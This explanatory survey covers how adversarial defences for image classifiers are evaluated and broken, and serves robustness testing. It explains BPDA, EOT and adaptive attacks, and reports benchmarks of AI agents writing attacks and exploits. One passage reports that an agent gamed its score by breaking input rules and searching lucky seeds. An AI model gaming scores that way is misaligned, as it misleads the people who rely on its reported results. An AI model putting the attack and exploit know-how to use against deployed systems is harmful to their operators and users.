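Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, showed how often developers had misread their own results. They studied nine defences from ICLR 2018, a leading machine learning conference, all of which claimed to withstand white-box attacks. Seven did well because attacks couldn't use their gradients. Within each defence's own perturbation budget, the researchers cut the accuracy of six to between 0% and 9%, and that of the seventh, a defence for MNIST, to 55%.

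### How a defence hides its gradients

Defensive distillation was a case of gradient masking because it flattened the loss without making the classifier robust. Athalye and colleagues found three ways a defence's design can do this, and a remedy for each.

Gradients shatter when part of the defence has no usable slope. If a program rounds every pixel value to the nearest tenth before the network receives it, values from 0.46 to 0.54 all become 0.5, so the slope is zero and PGD never leaves its starting point. The rounding doesn't make the classifier safer, because an attacker with a budget of 8/255 can still raise a pixel from 0.53 to 0.56, which the program rounds to 0.6. The change that reaches the network is then about three times as large as the attacker's.

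The remedy is backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA). The attack runs the real defence on the forward pass, but on the backward pass it replaces the step that blocks gradients with a similar function that has a usable gradient. If *g* is the rounding step and *f* the network, *g*(*x*) is close to *x*, so the attack treats the derivative of *g* as 1 and uses the gradient of *f* at *g*(*x*). Each gradient is slightly wrong, so the attack usually needs more iterations. Using the replacement on the forward pass too worked far less well, or not at all.

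A defence that crops or blurs each picture at random can also hinder an attack, because a gradient computed for one random version may be useless for the next. Expectation over transformation (EOT) averages the gradient over many random versions at every step. With 40 versions, the random part of the average shrinks by a factor of about six, the square root of 40.

Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, combined BPDA and EOT against ME-Net, which deletes random pixels and reconstructs the picture before classifying it. BPDA alone left ME-Net with 35% accuracy on CIFAR-10, or 50% in a version that also used adversarial training. Adding EOT, which averaged across 40 random deletions, lowered these figures to 15% and 32%. The same network design keeps over 40% accuracy with adversarial training alone, so adding ME-Net made the classifier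 less robust.

Gradients can also vanish or explode when a defence feeds a picture through a network repeatedly. Backpropagation multiplies together one factor per pass, so fifty factors of 0.8 give about 0.00001, and fifty factors of 1.2 give about 9,100. The attacker can avoid this by changing what the attack searches over. For example, if a defence pulls every picture towards a set of "natural" pictures, the attacker finds a function *h* that produces only pictures the defence does not change, then searches over the inputs of *h*, so the gradient no longer has to pass through the repeated step.

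### Checks on the attack

If an attack works properly, several relationships must hold that a tester can check without knowing how robust the classifier is. Athalye and colleagues listed violations of some of these as warning signs. *Indicators of Attack Failure* (Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues, 2021) introduced others and included code that measures them automatically.

1. Success reaches 100% as ε grows without limit. An attacker who may change everything can submit a picture of a different class, so wrong decisions certainly exist. An attack that can't find one is stuck. Ten pictures are enough for this check.
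2. A larger ε never lowers success. Every perturbation that fits within 4/255 also fits within 8/255.
3. More steps never weaken the attack. With the same starting point and step size, a run of 100 steps passes through every image that a run of 10 steps reaches. (APGD plans its step sizes around the total, so small reversals are possible there.) The loss should also have levelled off by the end. Pintor and colleagues' code raises a warning if the last ten steps bring 1% or more of the total improvement.
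4. Many steps beat one step. If FGSM does better than PGD, PGD has probably got stuck.
5. White-box attacks beat black-box attacks. Someone with the weights can ignore them and run the black-box attack, so the best white-box result can't really be worse. If Square Attack wins, the gradients are probably misleading.
6. Random sampling finds nothing that the gradient attack missed, even with 100,000 or more random points within the budget.
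7. The gradient exists and the loss is steady. A gradient of zero suggests a shattered one. For randomness and noise, the code measures the loss at 100 random points within an ℓ2 distance of 0.001 from the picture, and raises a warning if it differs by 10% or more on average.
8. The program keeps the best image it found, not the last. An attack may fool the classifier at step 60 and lose the wrong label by step 100. Pintor and colleagues found that the PGD code in Foolbox, CleverHans, ART and Torchattacks returned the last image. Against one randomised defence, this discarded a successful image for 33% of the pictures.
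9. Success against a simplified copy carries over to the real defence. If a tester removes a JPEG compression step to get a gradient and the resulting images fail once the step is back, the copy was a poor one.

Pintor and colleagues tested these checks on seven defences, most of which other researchers had already broken. They ran the developers' original attack and APGD with two losses, then fixed the problems the checks flagged. The table shows accuracy under attack on 100 images.

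| Defence | Original attack | APGD, cross-entropy | APGD, DLR | Repaired attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defensive distillation | 95% | 99% | 0% | 1% |
| k-winners-take-all | 67% | 35% | 28% | 9% |
| Random input transformations | 32% | 12% | 12% | 0% |
| Ensemble diversity | 48% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Turning a Weakness into a Strength (one detector) | 77% | 3% | 68% | 1% |
| JPEG compression | 74% | 51% | 70% | 1% |
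| Deep neural rejection | 75% | 2% | 20% | 3% |

The attack on ensemble diversity needed only more iterations of PGD, which the defense's developers had stopped after ten steps. The two APGD columns show the risk of relying on one loss. Cross-entropy failed completely against distillation, while one detector scored 68% under DLR but only 3% under cross-entropy. The checks did not flag an ordinary network, which scored 0% under PGD, or an adversarially trained one, which scored 48%.

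Every one of these tests on MNIST used an ε of 0.5, which lets an attacker turn every picture the same grey. The score at that budget therefore shows only whether the attack works, and a high score proves that it failed.

The unlimited attack also failed on six models that researchers generally regard as robust. It failed on two to five of the ten pictures for five of the models, and on all ten for the sixth. Pintor and colleagues call the published evaluations of all six unreliable, which seems too strong. An attack can stop making progress far from the original picture and still search the small region within 8/255 thoroughly. The result is a good reason to try another loss, but it doesn't show that the published figures are wrong. Passing every check doesn't prove that a classifier is robust either, because the checks cover only known faults.

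### Attacks designed for one defence

An adaptive attack uses full knowledge of a defence to target its weak point. Hardly any developers of defences ran one in 2017, but nearly all did by 2020. Yet Tramèr and colleagues circumvented all thirteen defences they took from leading conferences, using already well-known techniques. Many developers had reused an attack that had beaten an earlier defence without considering how to adapt it to their own.

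The k-winners-take-all defence is designed to hide its gradients. Each layer keeps its largest activations and sets the rest to zero, so a tiny change to the image can change which ones are kept and make the loss jump. The gradient describes only the small flat stretch between two jumps. Tramèr and colleagues averaged it over 20,000 random points around the image to find the overall slope of the loss. The developers had claimed 13.1% accuracy under attack for a plain network and 50.0% for an adversarially trained one. The new attack reduced these to 0% and 0.16% after 100 steps.

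Another defence looked sound when its developers attacked it. It has one detector per class and rejects a picture if the detector for the predicted class gives it a low score. The developers' attack first forced a wrong label, then raised the highest score among all the wrong classes' detectors. If the classifier said "cat", the attack might use its allowed changes to the picture to raise the truck detector's score, which doesn't affect whether the picture is rejected. Tramèr and colleagues instead picked one wrong class, pushed the classifier to that label and then raised that class's detector score, repeating this for every wrong class. Accuracy under attack fell from 30% to 11%, with the detectors set to reject 5% of ordinary pictures.

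They conclude from this case that a higher loss should always mean a more successful attack. An attack with a badly chosen loss can fail even if the optimiser works perfectly, and most of the numbered checks wouldn't reveal why.

An unusually large gap between an attack's success rates with two loss functions can be a sign that the attack is faulty. In the tests of the defence Turning a Weakness into a Strength, PGD succeeded 8.5% of the time with cross-entropy and over 32% with the logit difference, when the usual gap is a few percentage points. The developers' PGD code did not take the sign of the gradient. The length of the cross-entropy gradient can range from about 1 down to 0.00001 or less, so without the sign, many steps hardly changed the image. Using a correct PGD and searching for images that passed both of the defence's detection tests, Tramèr and colleagues reduced its CIFAR-10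 accuracy to 0% with no detections.

Evaluators can make a different mistake with randomised defences. Mixup inference blends each picture with random other pictures and averages the results. Its developers ran several PGD attacks and averaged the perturbations, which left about 57% accuracy because averaging failed attacks produces another failed attack. When Tramèr and colleagues instead ran PGD through the whole blending step, accuracy dropped to 43.9%, close to the network's 42.5% without the defence.

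They also state an informal theorem that, for any attack, someone can build a defence that stops it without being robust. Surviving many attacks is therefore weak evidence that a classifier is robust if none of them was designed for that classifier.

### Detectors

A defence can try to recognise and reject an altered picture instead of labelling it correctly. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (2017), Carlini and Wagner tested ten such detectors against three kinds of attacker: one who doesn't know there is a detector, one who knows its design but not its weights, and one who knows both.

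Two of the ten detectors were neural networks trained on adversarial examples. On MNIST, they caught 98% or more of the images from an attacker who didn't know about the detectors. On CIFAR-10, they could catch 70% only by also rejecting 40% of ordinary pictures, which would make most services unusable.

To simulate an attacker who knows everything about the system, Carlini and Wagner merged the classifier and one of these detectors into a single function with an extra class, "adversarial". The extra class's score is the detector's score plus one, multiplied by the classifier's highest logit. If the highest logit is 10, a detector score of 0.2 gives the extra class 12, so the picture is labeled adversarial, while a detector score of −0.2 gives it 8, so the classifier's label stands. The Carlini-Wagner attack can then treat the whole system as one classifier and look for any other label. It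 succeeded on every MNIST picture, with perturbations only about 10% longer than before. On CIFAR-10 the increase was under 5%.

None of the ten detectors withstood an attack designed to defeat it. Five added no robustness, three added a little and two helped only on simple data such as MNIST.

A later detector relied on the idea that noise changes the logits of adversarial examples more than those of ordinary pictures. Its developers claimed that it detected 71.4% of attacks. Tramèr and colleagues noticed that standard attacks are detectable for opposite reasons: PGD makes the classifier unusually confident, while minimum-norm attacks stop so close to the decision boundary that a little noise undoes them. Their own attack avoided both problems by matching the logits of a real photograph from another class, much as Sabour and colleagues matched features. The detector then caught 17% of the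 images in one configuration and 10% in another. When the attack also averaged over the noise, the detector caught none.

### AutoAttack and RobustBench

Few testers can design a new attack for every classifier, so Croce and Hein assembled a standard minimum test called AutoAttack. It has no settings to tune and runs four attacks:

- APGD with cross-entropy.
- APGD with the targeted DLR loss, aimed at the nine highest-scoring wrong classes in turn.
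- FAB, a white-box minimum-norm attack, aimed at the same nine classes.
- Square Attack, with up to 5,000 queries per picture.

The gradient attacks use 100 iterations per run, and Square Attack can expose a model that masks its gradients.

AutoAttack combines the results image by image, and an image counts as robust only if it survives all four attacks. Suppose a test has 1,000 images, of which 770 survive attack A, 790 survive attack B and 753 survive both. Robust accuracy is 75.3%, because a real attacker would use whichever attack works on each image. Averaging the two results would give 78%, and using only the better attack, A, would give 77%, which misses the 17 images that only B fools. A tester has to record the outcome for each image, because with the same totals for A and B, anything from 560 to 770 images could survive both.

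A classifier's accuracy can vary widely from one attack to another. One 2019 model kept 59.09% accuracy under APGD with cross-entropy, 33.61% under targeted APGD, 31.19% under FAB and 64.22% under Square Attack. It classified only 29.35% of the images correctly under all four attacks, about half of the 58.6% that its developers had reported.

Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 published models without random components and found a lower robust accuracy than the developers had reported for all but one. The drop exceeded 10 percentage points for 13 models and 30 points for eight. For the one exception, AutoAttack's robust accuracy was 0.03 points higher than the figure from a PGD attack with 180 restarts. For randomised defences, a modified version of AutoAttack averages 20 gradients per step and leaves out FAB, whose adversarial images lie so close to the decision boundary that randomness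 can make the model classify them correctly again.

RobustBench uses AutoAttack to test the models submitted to its leaderboard. According to *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (2022), it lists each model's accuracy under AutoAttack and its lowest known accuracy under any attack. RobustBench also marks an evaluation as possibly flawed if Square Attack does better than the gradient attacks.

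AutoAttack can still miss many adversarial examples. It left a k-winners-take-all network with 18.50% accuracy, while Tramèr and colleagues reduced the accuracy of the ones they tested to nearly zero. It also can't test most detectors without changes, because they may reject an image instead of labelling it. Talluri cites a newer attack, Margin Decomposition, that outperformed AutoAttack on 16 of 20 defended models. A classifier that scores well against AutoAttack therefore still needs to be tested with an adaptive attack, and the good score justifies the work of designing one.

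### Adversarial training, and when it misleads

Adversarial training is the main defence that has held up. For each batch of training pictures, the software runs an attack such as PGD against the current network, then adjusts the weights to classify the altered pictures correctly. In symbols, training looks for the weights *θ* that minimise the average of

max *L*(*x* + *δ*, *y*; *θ*) over all *δ* with ‖*δ*‖∞ ≤ ε

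Athalye and colleagues found no sign of masked gradients in the version by Mądry's group. Mądry's group had already tested for all the warning signs that Athalye and colleagues described. AutoAttack later lowered that model's reported accuracy on CIFAR-10 only from 47.04% to 44.04%.

TRADES, a popular variant, replaces the single loss with two terms:

cross-entropy on the original picture + *β* × max KL(*f*(*x*), *f*(*x* + *δ*))

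KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how much two sets of probabilities differ. The second term penalises the network for changing its output under attack, and *β* sets the weight of that penalty. Li, Liang and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Overestimation and Instability in TRADES*, found that this training sometimes produces masked gradients by chance. They trained two networks on CIFAR-100, a set of photographs in 100 classes, with identical settings but different random seeds.

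| Run | No attack | PGD, 10 steps | Square Attack | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regular | 53.63% | 24.41% | 24.26% | 20.27% |
| Unstable | 55.93% | 28.72% | 12.15% | 10.42% |

A developer who used ten-step PGD to choose between the two networks, as is common, would pick the one that is half as robust. Check 5 exposes the problem because Square Attack does far better than PGD on the unstable network.

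With *β* at 3 and a learning rate of 0.1, all ten training runs failed at a batch size of 128, seven failed at 256 and none failed at 512. At a batch size of 128, raising *β* to 6 reduced the failures to one in ten, and lowering the learning rate to 0.01 eliminated them. These failures don't discredit TRADES as a whole, because Square Attack did worse than APGD on the original TRADES model for CIFAR-10, as it should, and AutoAttack lowered that model's reported accuracy by only 3.35 points.

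Li and colleagues think that the network overfits to the attack used in training, learning to make that attack's gradients useless instead of becoming robust. In some bad runs, the network briefly classified attacked training pictures better than the originals, which should never happen.

Their preferred diagnostic, the first-order stationary condition (FOSC), uses the gradient at the image where the attack stopped to estimate how much further the loss could rise within the budget. Under ℓ∞, a pixel value that has moved by ε in the direction of its slope adds nothing to the estimate, while one that has moved by ε the wrong way adds 2ε times the size of its slope. A high total means that the attack stopped too early or moved pixels in the wrong direction. When FOSC rises above a threshold during training, the researchers add random noise to the training images, which can bring the network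 back to normal.

### Purification with diffusion models

A purifier tries to remove the perturbation before the picture reaches the classifier, usually with a diffusion model, a network that learns to remove noise step by step. The defence adds random noise to mask the perturbation, uses the diffusion model to clean the picture and passes the result to an ordinary classifier.

Telling a robust classifier from a failed attack is very hard. *DiffAttack* (2023) attributes AutoAttack's failure on purifiers to vanishing or exploding gradients, the memory needed to compute them and the large amount of randomness. *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification* (2023) notes that most developers had treated BPDA as the strongest available attack. The DiffPure defence did use full gradients, but computed them with a method whose accuracy depends on a numerical solver.

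In *Keep It Real* (2025), an attack on one purifier at 8/255 failed, with accuracy moving from 68.0% to 69.0%. The attack had no measurable effect, and the extra point is probably chance. A later attack succeeded against a weaker purifier with only nine diffusion steps, but it took two days on two data-centre graphics processors.

*DiffBreak* (Kassis, Hengartner and Yu, 2025) argues that purifiers had looked robust because earlier tests used faulty gradients and too few random trials. According to Talluri, the purifiers' robustness collapsed once the researchers corrected both, even when the system took a majority vote over several purified copies. The number of trials matters because an attacker can submit the same picture repeatedly. If a purifier gives the right label 90% of the time, ten independent attempts give the attacker a 65% chance of at least one wrong label.

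*DiffBreak* also includes an attack that makes broad, smooth changes, which a denoiser tends to leave in place. *TARO* (2026) reports that this attack reduced two standard purifiers to 0.0% accuracy on CIFAR-10. The attack limits the change by perceptual similarity and not by an ℓ∞ or ℓ2 budget, so the result doesn't refute a robustness claim stated in those norms, but it does suggest that the purifiers offer little practical protection. *TARO*'s new purifier kept 90.10% accuracy under the same attack. But the attack was made for older purifiers, and the history of detectors and randomised defences is a reason not to call the new one robust until outsiders have tested it with an attack designed for it.

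### What robustness costs in accuracy

The best models on RobustBench lose some accuracy on ordinary pictures. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, July 2026), a survey of all 186 models in four of the leaderboard's categories, measures this loss. It compares each robust model with the best ordinary model for the same pictures, and with an ordinary model of the same or a similar design. The last two columns give the average loss in percentage points.

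| Pictures and budget | Most robust model, no attack | Same model, AutoAttack | Loss against similar design | Loss against best ordinary model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞, 8/255 | 93.6% | 75.28% | 7.6 | 12.0 |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2, 0.5 | 95.51% | 87.28% | 3.5 | 7.7 |
| CIFAR-100, ℓ∞, 8/255 | 75.13% | 44.78% | 17.5 | 29.5 |
| ImageNet, ℓ∞, 4/255 | 78.80% | 62.12% | 8.5 | 17.9 |

CIFAR-10 has 10,000 test images. The most robust model under ℓ∞ classifies about 9,360 correctly without an attack, and AutoAttack makes it misclassify roughly 1,830 of those, or about one in five. The true number of vulnerable images may be higher, since a stronger attack could succeed where AutoAttack failed.

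The comparison with similar designs better estimates how much accuracy is lost to robust training itself, because the best ordinary models also benefit from newer designs. The estimate is approximate because, for about half of the models, Bunzel found no published accuracy for the exact design and used that of a related one. Counting only exact matches reduces the CIFAR-100 loss to 14.0 points, but leaves only ten models. About a quarter of the robust CIFAR models were also trained on extra data, which may hide some of the lost accuracy.

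The averages include many old models, so they overstate how much accuracy a developer would lose today. The most robust CIFAR-10 model is 5.9 percentage points less accurate than the best ordinary one, which gets 99.5% right. That still means 59,000 more mistakes per million ordinary pictures, with no benefit to a service that nobody attacks.

The RobustBench records are old, since the newest model there dates from 2024. The strongest of the four robust ImageNet classifiers that Reznik and colleagues tested scored 62.3% under AutoAttack on 1,000 images, about level with the leaderboard's best. The leaderboard covers only submitted models, so a better one may exist elsewhere.

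Attacks give an upper bound on a classifier's robust accuracy, and a certificate adds a lower bound by proving that no perturbation within the budget can change the decision, including any found by future attacks. For one MNIST model at an ℓ∞ budget of 0.3, Croce and Hein report a proven robust accuracy of at least 93.32%, while accuracy under AutoAttack was 93.96%, so the true figure is known to within 0.64 points. The proof holds only for the stated norm and budget, and the methods have been hard to extend to larger images and budgets. In 2020, Croce and Hein judged that certified models couldn't yet compete with adversarial training on CIFAR-10 at large budgets. Randomised smoothing, which certifies ℓ2 robustness, classifies many noisy copies of each image and picks the most common label, so each decision takes many times the usual computation. The software that checks the proofs can also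 be wrong, and Talluri cites a benchmark that found bugs in three established verifiers.

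## Using AI agents to write the attack

A library can run PGD on any classifier that supplies a gradient, and Talluri's Auto-ART can choose among ready-made attacks. Neither can read the paper and code behind a new defence, work out why PGD fails on it and write an attack that succeeds. Specialists have done this separately for each defence. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) notes that simple algorithms such as PGD broke image defences far more reliably than any person could by hand, but that people usually still had to write the code for the strongest attacks. An AI agent could take over that job. An agent here is a language model that can read and write files, run programs and use the output to decide what to do next.

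A very small flaw can break a defence. Sabre, a defence published in 2024, filters noise out of a picture and reconstructs it before classification. The *'adversarial examples' directory*, an online bibliography, lists a paper by Nicholas Carlini from the same year with the subtitle "Fixing 1 Line of Code Breaks Sabre". A tester who only changes an attack's settings is unlikely to find such a flaw.

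### How AutoAdvExBench works

*AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues, 2025) measures how often agents can break published defences without human help. To collect a large and varied set of defences, the researchers downloaded almost all of the 612,495 papers uploaded to the preprint server arXiv over ten years. A simple text classifier reduced these to just over 10,000 that might concern adversarial machine learning, and the language model GPT-4o picked out 1,652 that might describe a defence. The researchers dropped papers with no link to code, then went through the rest by hand and kept 211 defences different enough to be worth attacking separately.

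Most of the 211 didn't run, even after a few hours of work on each, usually because of outdated libraries or missing instructions. That left 46 papers, so an outside tester would have been stuck on more than three quarters of these defences before attempting an attack. The 46 papers gave 51 implementations, because some papers propose several defences and other researchers had written their own versions of some defences.

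The benchmark also includes 24 defences from a Google self-study course on evaluating robustness. The course's creators took them from the literature and rewrote them to be as short and clear as possible. Comparing an agent's results on the two sets shows how much of its success depends on tidy code.

For each defence, the agent can receive:

- the paper and the source code
- a working program that runs the defence on an image
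- a perturbation budget, which is an ℓ∞ limit of 8/255 for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet and 0.3 for MNIST
- 1,000 images to attack.

The agent has to return 1,000 altered images within the perturbation budget. It can use any method, with no limit on computing time or failed attempts. In early trials, giving the agent the paper describing the defence didn't help and sometimes made the results worse, mainly because the agent got stuck before the description could be useful.

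A program can score an attack without human judgement by running the real defence on the returned images and counting the correct labels. Carlini and colleagues recommend showing the robust accuracy of every defence, sorted from lowest to highest. To summarise the results in a single number, they count a defence as broken if the attack brings its accuracy below half of its accuracy on unaltered images. They also suggest reporting the average robust accuracy over all the defences, which is 85.8% if the images are returned unchanged.

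### The scores

The table gives the results from the version published in July 2025 at ICML, a machine learning conference. Both named models are from the company Anthropic.

| Agent | Teaching versions broken | Real implementations broken |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 75% | 13% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 79% | 30% |
| Strongest ensemble of agents | 87% | 37% |

The number of defences the two models broke differed by only one on the 24 teaching versions, but on the real code Opus 4 broke more than twice as many as the other model. A tester who had compared them only on the teaching versions would have concluded that they were about equally useful.

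Small differences in the right-hand column don't mean much. An earlier version of the paper, from March 2025, gives Sonnet 3.5's total as six of the 51 real implementations in one place and nine in another.

These scores also depend on the software around the model. GPT-4o, o1 and Sonnet 3.5 broke no defences when they were given only the paper and code and asked for an attack, even with eight attempts. Letting them run their code and correct errors for up to 30 rounds raised the best total to three defences. General-purpose coding agents did little better. The agent that achieved the higher scores follows four fixed steps, modelled on how a human expert would proceed.

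### Where the agents got stuck

Of the models tested in the March version, Claude Sonnet 3.7 got furthest on the real code. The table shows how many of the 51 implementations it got through at each step.

| Step | What the agent has to produce | Completed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A program that takes pixel values and returns class probabilities | 31 |
| 2 | A version of that program with gradients | 22 |
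| 3 | A working FGSM attack, to check that the gradient is useful | 13 |
| 4 | A working PGD attack | 11 |

Half of the 40 failures came at the first step, before the agent attacked anything. Many defences alter the picture with ordinary Python code that is hard to convert into operations on arrays of numbers. With some randomised defences, the agent wrote a correct program but didn't recognise it as such, because the outputs differed slightly from run to run.

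Gradient masking causes trouble in the second step, because the agent often has to substitute a usable gradient, as BPDA does. In one case, the agent wrote a replacement gradient that returned the sum of the input pixels. The program appeared to work because the sum wasn't zero, but the sum gave no information about which pixels to change.

In a few cases the agent got PGD running, but the attack changed the image without bringing it any closer to a wrong label. Sonnet 3.7 never found a fix. Diagnosing such failures is the expert's main contribution, so the agents of early 2025 mostly saved testers the tedious work of getting a standard attack to run on someone else's code.

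The results for individual defences fit this reading. Sonnet 3.5 cut the accuracy of a k-winners-take-all network from 85.0% to 2.0%. But it only cut the accuracy of Turning a Weakness into a Strength from 49.1% to 36.4%, and human experts had reduced that defence's accuracy to 0% five years earlier.

More reasoning didn't help either. Sonnet 3.7 reduced the accuracy of one version of Sabre from 99.8% to 3.1%, but only to 98.9% with extended reasoning switched on. Sonnet 3.5's success rate also fell when a second model, o3-mini, advised it after every five actions.

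### Why real defences were harder

Carlini and colleagues attribute the gap between 87% and 37% mainly to differences in the code. The weak point is easy to see in a teaching version, but may sit among a thousand irrelevant lines in a real one. Some of the real code is also old, which makes it harder to attack. Sixteen of the 51 real implementations use TensorFlow 1, and none of the models in the March version broke any of them. The agents kept calling functions that don't exist in TensorFlow 1 and spent most of their time on the resulting errors.

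The scoring rule adds to the gap because some of the real defences work. The collection includes TRADES and several other forms of adversarial training. The benchmark's TRADES network classifies 85.4% of unaltered images correctly, so an agent must lower its accuracy below 42.7% to score, and the best attempt lowered it only to 57.2%. AutoAttack barely reduced the published figure for the original TRADES model, so even a perfect agent would probably fail against this network. The highest possible score on the real set is therefore below 100%, though nobody knows by how much. If eight of the 51 implementations were this robust, leaving them out would raise the ensemble's score from 37% to about 44%. That is still about half of 87%, so most of the gap must come from the code.

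### The limits of the benchmark

Published attacks already break some of the defences, and the models may have seen these attacks in training. Carlini and colleagues didn't think this had inflated the scores much, because success rates were low and giving the model the published attack paper didn't improve them significantly. The second reason is stronger, but the models tested couldn't yet make good use of such a paper, and a newer model might. The researchers have also put the agents' attack logs online, in *Traces for Automatic Exploitation of Adversarial Example Defenses*, so later models may have trained on those as well. A high score from a 2026 model would be most convincing on defences published after its training data ends.

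Research code is also messier and less documented than the code that companies run, but it is much shorter, so the scores could overstate or understate how well an agent would do on a commercial system. Because the researchers had to get dozens of defences running, they may have used simplified versions or poor settings for some. They warn that a successful attack in the benchmark doesn't prove that the original defence is broken.

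An agent can also score without understanding a defence, since attacks that need no gradient, such as Square Attack, break many defences. This hardly matters to a tester, because any wrong label within the budget counts as a successful attack. But it means the score isn't a pure measure of whether an agent can diagnose a defence.

### Newer models and similar tasks

Opus 4 is long out of date, but nobody appears to have published an AutoAdvExBench score for any later model. The 37% figure dates from mid-2025 and is probably far too low for current agents.

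The most similar test, *AIRTBench* (Dawson, Mulla and colleagues, 2025), is older still. It gave agents 70 security challenges in which they had to attack an AI system, seeing only its answers, and recover a hidden string as proof of success. On the challenges that involved fooling an image model, GPT-4.5 succeeded in 48.8% of its runs, Claude 3.7 Sonnet in 47.5% and Gemini 2.5 Pro in 27.5%. All three scored zero on the equivalent audio challenges. The agents had no defence code to read, so the results are more relevant to black-box attacks than to the task in AutoAdvExBench.

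Dawson and colleagues also report that agents solved in minutes what took people hours or days, and that they were more than 5,000 times faster on hard challenges. The comparison is hard to believe as a measure of work, because the average human time for one challenge is 2,439.9 hours, or more than 100 days without a break. The human times almost certainly include time when people were doing something else.

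Wu, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *AttackPilot*, automated a different job, running ready-made privacy attacks on image classifiers. One such attack is used to infer whether a particular picture was in the training data. Their agent used GPT-4o, already an old model, and completed every attack on all 20 test services at an average cost of $0.627 per run. Its accuracy on the training-data attack was 1.0% below a human expert's, who used a standard toolkit with its default settings. A general-purpose agent with the same scripts completed only 26.3% of the tasks. Even a modest model can thus choose sensible settings for existing attacks if someone has written good instructions for it. Many of the mistakes people make with attack libraries are poor choices of settings.

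In 2026 tests of ordinary software security, Claude Mythos Preview produced working exploits for 157 vulnerabilities and GPT-5.5 for 120, according to *ExploitGym*. The Decoder's *New benchmark shows Claude Mythos and GPT-5.5 can develop real browser exploits* describes a test on 41 vulnerabilities in V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in Chrome. Mythos Preview, with occasional human hints, gained full control of the target on 21 of them. These results suggest that large, untidy code, the main obstacle for the agents of 2025, is now a much smaller one, although finding a memory error in a browser isn't the same as finding a masked gradient. *Claudini* (2026) reports that agents have also designed attack algorithms against language models that outperform all the published ones they were compared with.

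### What cheap expertise changes

In the March 2025 tests, the language model cost from $0.51 per defence for Sonnet 3.5 to $3.74 for o1. Working through the 75 defences took 24 to 56 hours on a machine with one graphics processor. At $0.51 each, attempts on all 51 real implementations cost $26. That is about $4 for each of the six that Sonnet 3.5 broke by the lower count, less than the cost of a few minutes of a specialist's time.

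This removes testers' usual excuse for skipping an adaptive attack. *Claudini* argues that any new defence should at least survive attacks written by agents. That is reasonable for image classifiers too, since the developer already has the code, weights and test images that an agent needs. It would also help if developers kept their code working, so that outsiders could run a better agent on the same defence a year later.

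If an agent can't get past the first step and returns the images unchanged, the defence keeps all of its accuracy, as it does after any failed attack. Anyone who reports that "an AI agent could not break this defence" should state how far the agent got and whether its attack passes the usual checks. The tester can also give the same agent a defence that people have already broken. If the agent fails there too, its failure on the new defence is very little evidence that the new defence is robust.

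An agent's successes also need checking. In the *Claudini* experiments, one agent ran out of legitimate improvements and began to game the score by using longer inputs than the rules allowed and searching for lucky random seeds. The gains didn't carry over to test cases it hadn't seen. An agent attacking an image classifier could similarly exceed ε, or attack a simplified copy of the defence instead of the real one. The agent shouldn't be able to edit the program that measures the perturbation and counts the labels, and that program should run the complete defence on the saved files.

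Attackers gain most from AI agents when a defence's code is public and nobody has had time to look for its weaknesses. They can try many such defences for a few dollars each and need only one attack to succeed.

An agent attacking a private filter would not have the source code or running copy that AutoAdvExBench provides. It could write the query script or train the substitute model, but it would face the same query limits as a person.

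## What these attacks mean for content scanners and other deployed systems

In most laboratory tests, the classifier receives exactly the pixel values that the attack computed. A deployed system often receives different values, because saving, uploading or photographing a picture changes them. An attack that works in the laboratory may therefore fail against the same classifier once it is deployed.

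### What survives outside the laboratory

Saving a picture as an 8-bit file rounds every value to one of 256 levels. FGSM at 8/255 loses nothing, because it moves values by whole levels, but a minimum-norm attack can lose much of its perturbation. On ImageNet, the Carlini-Wagner attack reached an average ℓ2 distance of 0.32. Spread evenly over the 268,203 values of an Inception v3 picture, that is about 0.16 of a level per value, which rounding would erase. Real perturbations are uneven, so some changes would remain, but the potential loss shows why Carlini and Wagner checked and repaired their images after rounding.

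JPEG compression describes each small block of a picture as a mixture of coarse and fine patterns, then rounds the fine ones most heavily. *Architecture-Agnostic Feature Synergy for Universal Defense Against Heterogeneous Generative Threats* (2026) notes that pixel-level attacks often rely on faint, fine-grained noise, which JPEG compression easily filters out.

*TIGA* (2026) measured how compression and resizing affect attacks that make detectors label AI-generated pictures "real". After compression at JPEG quality 30, 29.43% of PGD's pictures still passed as real, compared with 2.43% for SimBA, a black-box attack that builds its perturbation from many small changes. After the pictures were shrunk by a factor of four, PGD, SimBA and Square Attack each succeeded less than 10% of the time, while TIGA's own attack succeeded 78.42% of the time. TIGA alters the content that the image generator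 produces instead of adding a fine pattern on top, so there is less for compression or resizing to remove. *How stealthy is stealthy?* (2025) also found that very few of SimBA's pictures still worked after JPEG compression.

TIGA's attack scored even higher at quality 10, with 97.29%, but the compression itself may explain part of that. The older attacks did worst at qualities between 30 and 75 and recovered under heavier compression, presumably because it pushed the detectors towards "real". In *Tricking Synthetic Image Detectors with Amortized Generative Attacks* (2026), compression alone at quality 75 cut the share of unattacked fake pictures that the detector GramNet recognised from 93.54% to 0.48%, while blurring raised it to 98.67%. A tester therefore has to process unattacked pictures in the same way and use them as the baseline.

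*Training-Free Reconstruction-Based AI-Generated Image Detectors Are Inherently Vulnerable to Adversarial Examples* (2026) reports that light compression made three detectors slightly more resistant to an attack, but heavier compression cancelled the benefit. The detectors generally still misclassified the altered pictures.

In a much rougher test, Kurakin and colleagues printed their pictures on an office printer, photographed the pages with a phone under ordinary indoor lighting, and gave the cropped photographs to Inception v3. The table shows the destruction rate, the share of successful adversarial examples that the classifier classified correctly after this treatment. The budgets are in pixel levels out of 255.

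| Attack | ε = 2 | ε = 4 | ε = 8 | ε = 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 61.1% | 46.7% | 33.3% | 12.5% |
| BIM | 71.7% | 52.4% | 52.1% | 40.4% |
| BIM aimed at the least likely class | 82.1% | 90.3% | 86.3% | 72.2% |

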